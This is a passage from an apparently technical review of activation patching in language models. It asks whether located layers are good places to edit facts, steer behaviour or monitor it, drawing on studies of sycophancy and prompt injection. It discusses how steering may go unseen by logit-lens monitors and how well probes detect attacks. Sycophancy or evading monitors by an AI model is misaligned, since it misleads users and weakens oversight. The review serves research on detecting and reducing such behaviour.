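Comparisons within one study are the best evidence that two behaviours differ, because the researchers used the same method for both. Studies of different behaviours usually also differ in the patch site, the measure and the way of choosing a layer. For example, the prompt-injection study found a late rise in Qwen3-4B, but it used an average donor and counted whole replies, so its layers aren't directly comparable with those for sycophancy.

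| Difference in results | Difference in behaviour | Difference in method | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Kumarappan and Mujoo, patching restores more when Llama's own earlier replies contain the majority's wrong arguments than when the user's message does | Who appears to be speaking | None | Behaviour |
| In Yan and colleagues, activation differences predict recommendations well for hints at a Black user and poorly for hints at a white user | Which hints appear, and whether they change the recommendations | The procedure is the same, but the chosen layers vary by condition | Mostly behaviour |
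| Sycophancy at layer 32 in Wang and colleagues, and at layers 14 to 18 in Kumarappan and Mujoo | One user's opinion, or arguments from three models | One layer chosen by logit-lens KL, or patches at many layers | Mostly method |
| A high effect from layer 0 in Van Koevering and Field, and none up to layer 12 in Kumarappan and Mujoo | Style of the request, or pressure to change an answer | Probably many tokens and KL from the unpatched run, or the last token and the right answer's probability | Method could explain it |
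| An effect that keeps growing to the last layers in Scott and colleagues, and one that levels off at layer 18 in Kumarappan and Mujoo | Predicting the next word, or choosing a letter | Token overlap and a ratio of KL divergences, or probability | Unclear, though the KL ratio exaggerates the late growth |
| Many heads needed in Dura and colleagues, and one token's state enough in Kumarappan and Mujoo | Reasoning over many tokens, or a single choice | Single head outputs, or the whole residual stream | Unclear until both use the same patch site |

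## Whether a located layer is the right place to edit, steer or monitor

Researchers often locate a layer because they want to rewrite a fact in its weights (editing), add a vector to its activations while the model runs (steering), or read its activations to detect a behaviour (monitoring). A patching profile doesn't directly measure how well a layer suits any of these uses, and studies that compare them with patching suggest that the profile is only a rough guide.

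### Editing facts

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit with their method, ROME, which treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. At the last token of a subject such as "Space Needle", W maps a key vector k to a value vector v = Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME searches for a new value that makes the model place the Space Needle in a different city, then adjusts W so that k maps to that value. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on the average tracing effect.

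Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced the fact by restoring five MLP layers at a time, and made a separate edit at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

Tracing was a poor guide to editing, since facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

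These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

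Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and an edit at one layer can override what the others add. This fits how the residual stream works, because an edit only has to write the new answer where later layers will read it. The search for a new value can also find a vector unlike any the model would produce by itself. Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, but this doesn't establish where changing the weights can replace that fact. The study tested two models, each with at most 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts.

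### Later tests of editing

Even if tracing can't find the best layer to edit for each fact, averaging its effects across facts might still find a good region for the model as a whole. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared average tracing effects with editing success across layers in models that fill in masked tokens over several passes. The two had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA, but they diverged after the early-to-middle layers in Dream. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers to edit by measuring editing success directly.

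Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, also found that direct measurement works better. They edited GPT-2 XL and two newer models at every layer, and compared the best layers with those chosen by causal tracing and by a gradient-based estimate. These are the rewrite accuracies for GPT-2 XL on two benchmarks:

| How they chose the layer | WikiBio | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
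| Best layer for each query, found by trying them all | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Best single layer for all queries, found by trying them all | 0.826 | 0.987 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 0.748 | 0.959 |
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.942 |

The results in the first two rows are biased upward because the layer was chosen using the test queries. However, a layer that Datta and colleagues chose on 10% of a dataset did nearly as well on the other 90% as the best layer for those test queries. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models. Choosing the layer by causal tracing worked better than choosing at random, so causal tracing gives some information about where to edit.

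The choice of layer matters less with some editing methods. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate network to produce the edits. In a Gemma model, 95.2% of edits succeeded at the layers with the largest tracing effects, and 94.8% at the last three layers. The traced layers had a clearer advantage on a more detailed test of generalisation, where they scored 75.0 and the last three layers scored 70.9.

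A successful edit does not confirm that researchers have found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best intervention at attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. This intervention was about as effective as retraining the whole model for the same purpose, but the best interventions at 16 random heads often worked just as well. The random heads had looked much worse with a simpler intervention, so a weak intervention can exaggerate the importance of a location.

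Locating components first could still reduce side effects. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used patching to find heads involved in sycophancy and then trained only those heads. Training every weight also reduced sycophancy, but it made the model worse at general tasks. Full training changes far more weights, so the difference may come from how many weights were trained rather than which heads were chosen. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads would help distinguish these explanations.

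### Steering

To make a steering vector, researchers usually average a model's activations over examples of a behaviour and subtract the average over other examples. They add the vector to the residual stream as the model generates text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used KL divergence to choose the layer.

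They gave 500 tasks to models that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o labelled the passages where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. They then made a vector for each behaviour at each layer, and used attribution patching to estimate how much adding each vector would change the KL divergence of the next-token prediction.

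The estimates peaked in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues ignored high values in early layers because these mostly reflected individual tokens. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layers 15 to 18 in a small Qwen model, and layers 24 and 29 in a larger Qwen model. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors generally made the behaviours more common, and subtracting them made them less common.

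The steering worked, but the results cover only the chosen layers, so they don't show that other layers would have done worse. The score is the absolute size of the KL effect, which would also be high for a vector that simply damaged the output. The formula takes the gradient at the unpatched run, which should make every score zero if that run is also the reference. The published scores aren't zero, so the calculation must have differed from the formula, and it is unclear exactly what the curves measure.

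In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested steering across layers and so could compare it with patching. The study used six models and 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. The patching experiment steered both runs, using a vector made from a suitable prompt wording in one and a vector made from a different wording in the other. Recovery was measured as the share of correct answers, not as a KL score.

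Nadaf reports that the layers with the highest recovery overlap substantially with the best layers for steering. The averages in the paper's appendix give weaker support:

| Model | Layers where patching recovery reached 0.5 | Average best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
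| Mistral-7B, both versions | 14–22 | 13.2 |

The average steering layer is just below the patching range in three rows and far below it in the fourth. The steering layer could still fall within the patching range on individual tasks, but the experiment's design may explain some of the closeness. If two runs have the same prompt and differ only in the vector added at layer 11, their activations are identical before that layer, so patching those earlier layers can't have any effect. Recovery could then begin only at or after the steering layer, whatever the model does.

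It also matters whether the aim is to produce a behaviour or to remove it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found small sets of directions for different kinds of sycophancy. Adding them to neutral runs reproduced up to 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. Yan and colleagues had similar difficulty when they tried to remove a personalisation direction. A denoising profile is therefore more relevant to producing a behaviour, and a noising profile to suppressing it.

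### Monitoring

A monitor only has to read information, so it can work at a place that has no effect on the output, such as the unit with an output weight of zero in the digit-adding network.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found a similar difference in language models. They trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer after a user challenges it. The probes worked on the residual stream, MLPs and attention heads, but steering with them worked best in a few middle-layer heads.

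The best layer to monitor also depends on what the monitor should detect. In the prompt-injection study, a probe at layer 1 could detect an attempted attack, though a classifier did better at the causal peak. Predicting whether the attack will succeed probably requires a layer later than layer 1.

Nadaf argues that steering can be invisible to monitors based on the logit lens. For country capitals in the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best prompt wording. The correct answer was among the lens's ten most likely tokens at most 5.6% of the time. However, the lens was applied to unsteered prompts, which the model answered correctly only 8% of the time, so there were few correct answers for the lens to detect.

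The lens reading after steering is a fairer test, and it was still at most 7.8%. But if the lens covered the last layer, where it matches the model's output, the steered model must usually have started its reply with a different token from the one the lens was checking for. The accuracy score accepted the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, so a monitor that read a later position might have found it easily. The lens did detect steering on another task, naming an object's colour, where its score rose from 1.2% to 91.8% in an instruction-tuned Mistral model.

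### One weight matrix and a broad activation profile

Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026), links sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v and writes a proportional amount along a direction u. The largest one or few parts form the dominant subspace. Noël chose the layer from the weights alone, without patching or pairs of prompts.

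Shrinking the dominant part steadily reduced sycophancy. A companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the dominant part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do. Shrinking it strongly also affected other abilities, although one Gemma model became less sycophantic and better at reasoning. In the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, the behaviour was spread over many parts of the weights and the edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the decomposition.

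This result can hold even when the activation profile is high at many layers. Suppose a matrix in layer 10 responds to a user's opinion by writing a signal to agree, and attention copies this signal to the last token in layers 14 to 18. Patching the opinion's tokens would work from the embedding up to about layer 14, since an early patch replaces the opinion itself. Patching the last token would work from about layer 18 to the end. Together, the two profiles would cover most of the network, and neither would have a step at layer 10, even though a single matrix there wrote the signal.

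Kumarappan and Mujoo found a rise at layers 14 to 18 of a Mistral model. If that model resembles the one Noël studied, a narrow rise in an activation profile can occur even when no single matrix controls the behaviour.

An edit to a weight matrix also affects more than a patch does, because the model uses the same weights at every token of every prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore gives each weight two scores. One predicts how much removing the weight would suppress sycophancy, and the other predicts how much it would disturb behaviour worth keeping. The study protects the weights with the highest disturbance scores before it removes any others.

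### Testing a located layer in use

These results suggest the following procedure for steering or editing:

1. Decide what should change and how to measure it. Divide the prompts into a set for choosing layers, a set for tuning the intervention and a set for the final test. Keep prompts about the same subject in the same set.
2. Compute the profile on the first set and choose a few candidate layers. For a last-token profile, use the layers where recovery rises, not its highest point.
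3. Choose control layers before testing any intervention. They should match the candidates in number, type of sublayer and token position, and include both neighbouring layers and layers at other depths. Add the layer that people normally use for this model, if there is one.
4. Tune the intervention separately at every layer, with the same number of attempts. A strength that suits layer 20 may be too weak or too strong at layer 8.
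5. Measure success on the final set, and measure side effects on unrelated text.

For side effects, run the original and changed models on the same ordinary text and average the KL divergence over its N tokens:

side effect = (1/N) Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t)

Here p_t and q_t are the original and changed models' predictions for token t, given the same preceding text. The average can hide rare but severe changes, so reporting the 99th percentile too helps. KL doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so the researcher should add a test of general ability. After an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, prompts about other buildings in Seattle are a harder test than random text.

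Suppose a researcher steers at a located layer and at a control layer, with two strengths each:

| Layer | Strength | Prompts where the behaviour changed | KL on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (located) | Low | 60% | 0.01 |
| 15 (located) | High | 80% | 0.04 |
| 9 (control) | Low | 45% | 0.01 |
| 9 (control) | High | 80% | 0.16 |

At high strength, steering works equally often at both layers, but it produces four times the KL on unrelated text at the control layer. KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the predictions, so that change is about twice as large. Comparing success alone would miss this difference. At equal KL, steering changes the behaviour in 60% of prompts at the located layer and 45% at the control layer. If this advantage remains when the researcher resamples the prompts and adds more control layers, the profile has helped to find a better place to steer.

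When there is enough compute to test steering at every layer, the researcher can choose the layer that works best on the tuning set without first using the per-layer profile to shortlist candidates. The profile is then useful mainly for explaining why that layer works.

To test a candidate layer for monitoring, the researcher can train the same kind of probe there and at control layers, then compare how many cases each probe detects at the same false-alarm rate. The final test set should include kinds of attack or pressure that the training set didn't contain. Reading activations doesn't change the output, so false alarms on ordinary text replace KL as the measure of side effects.
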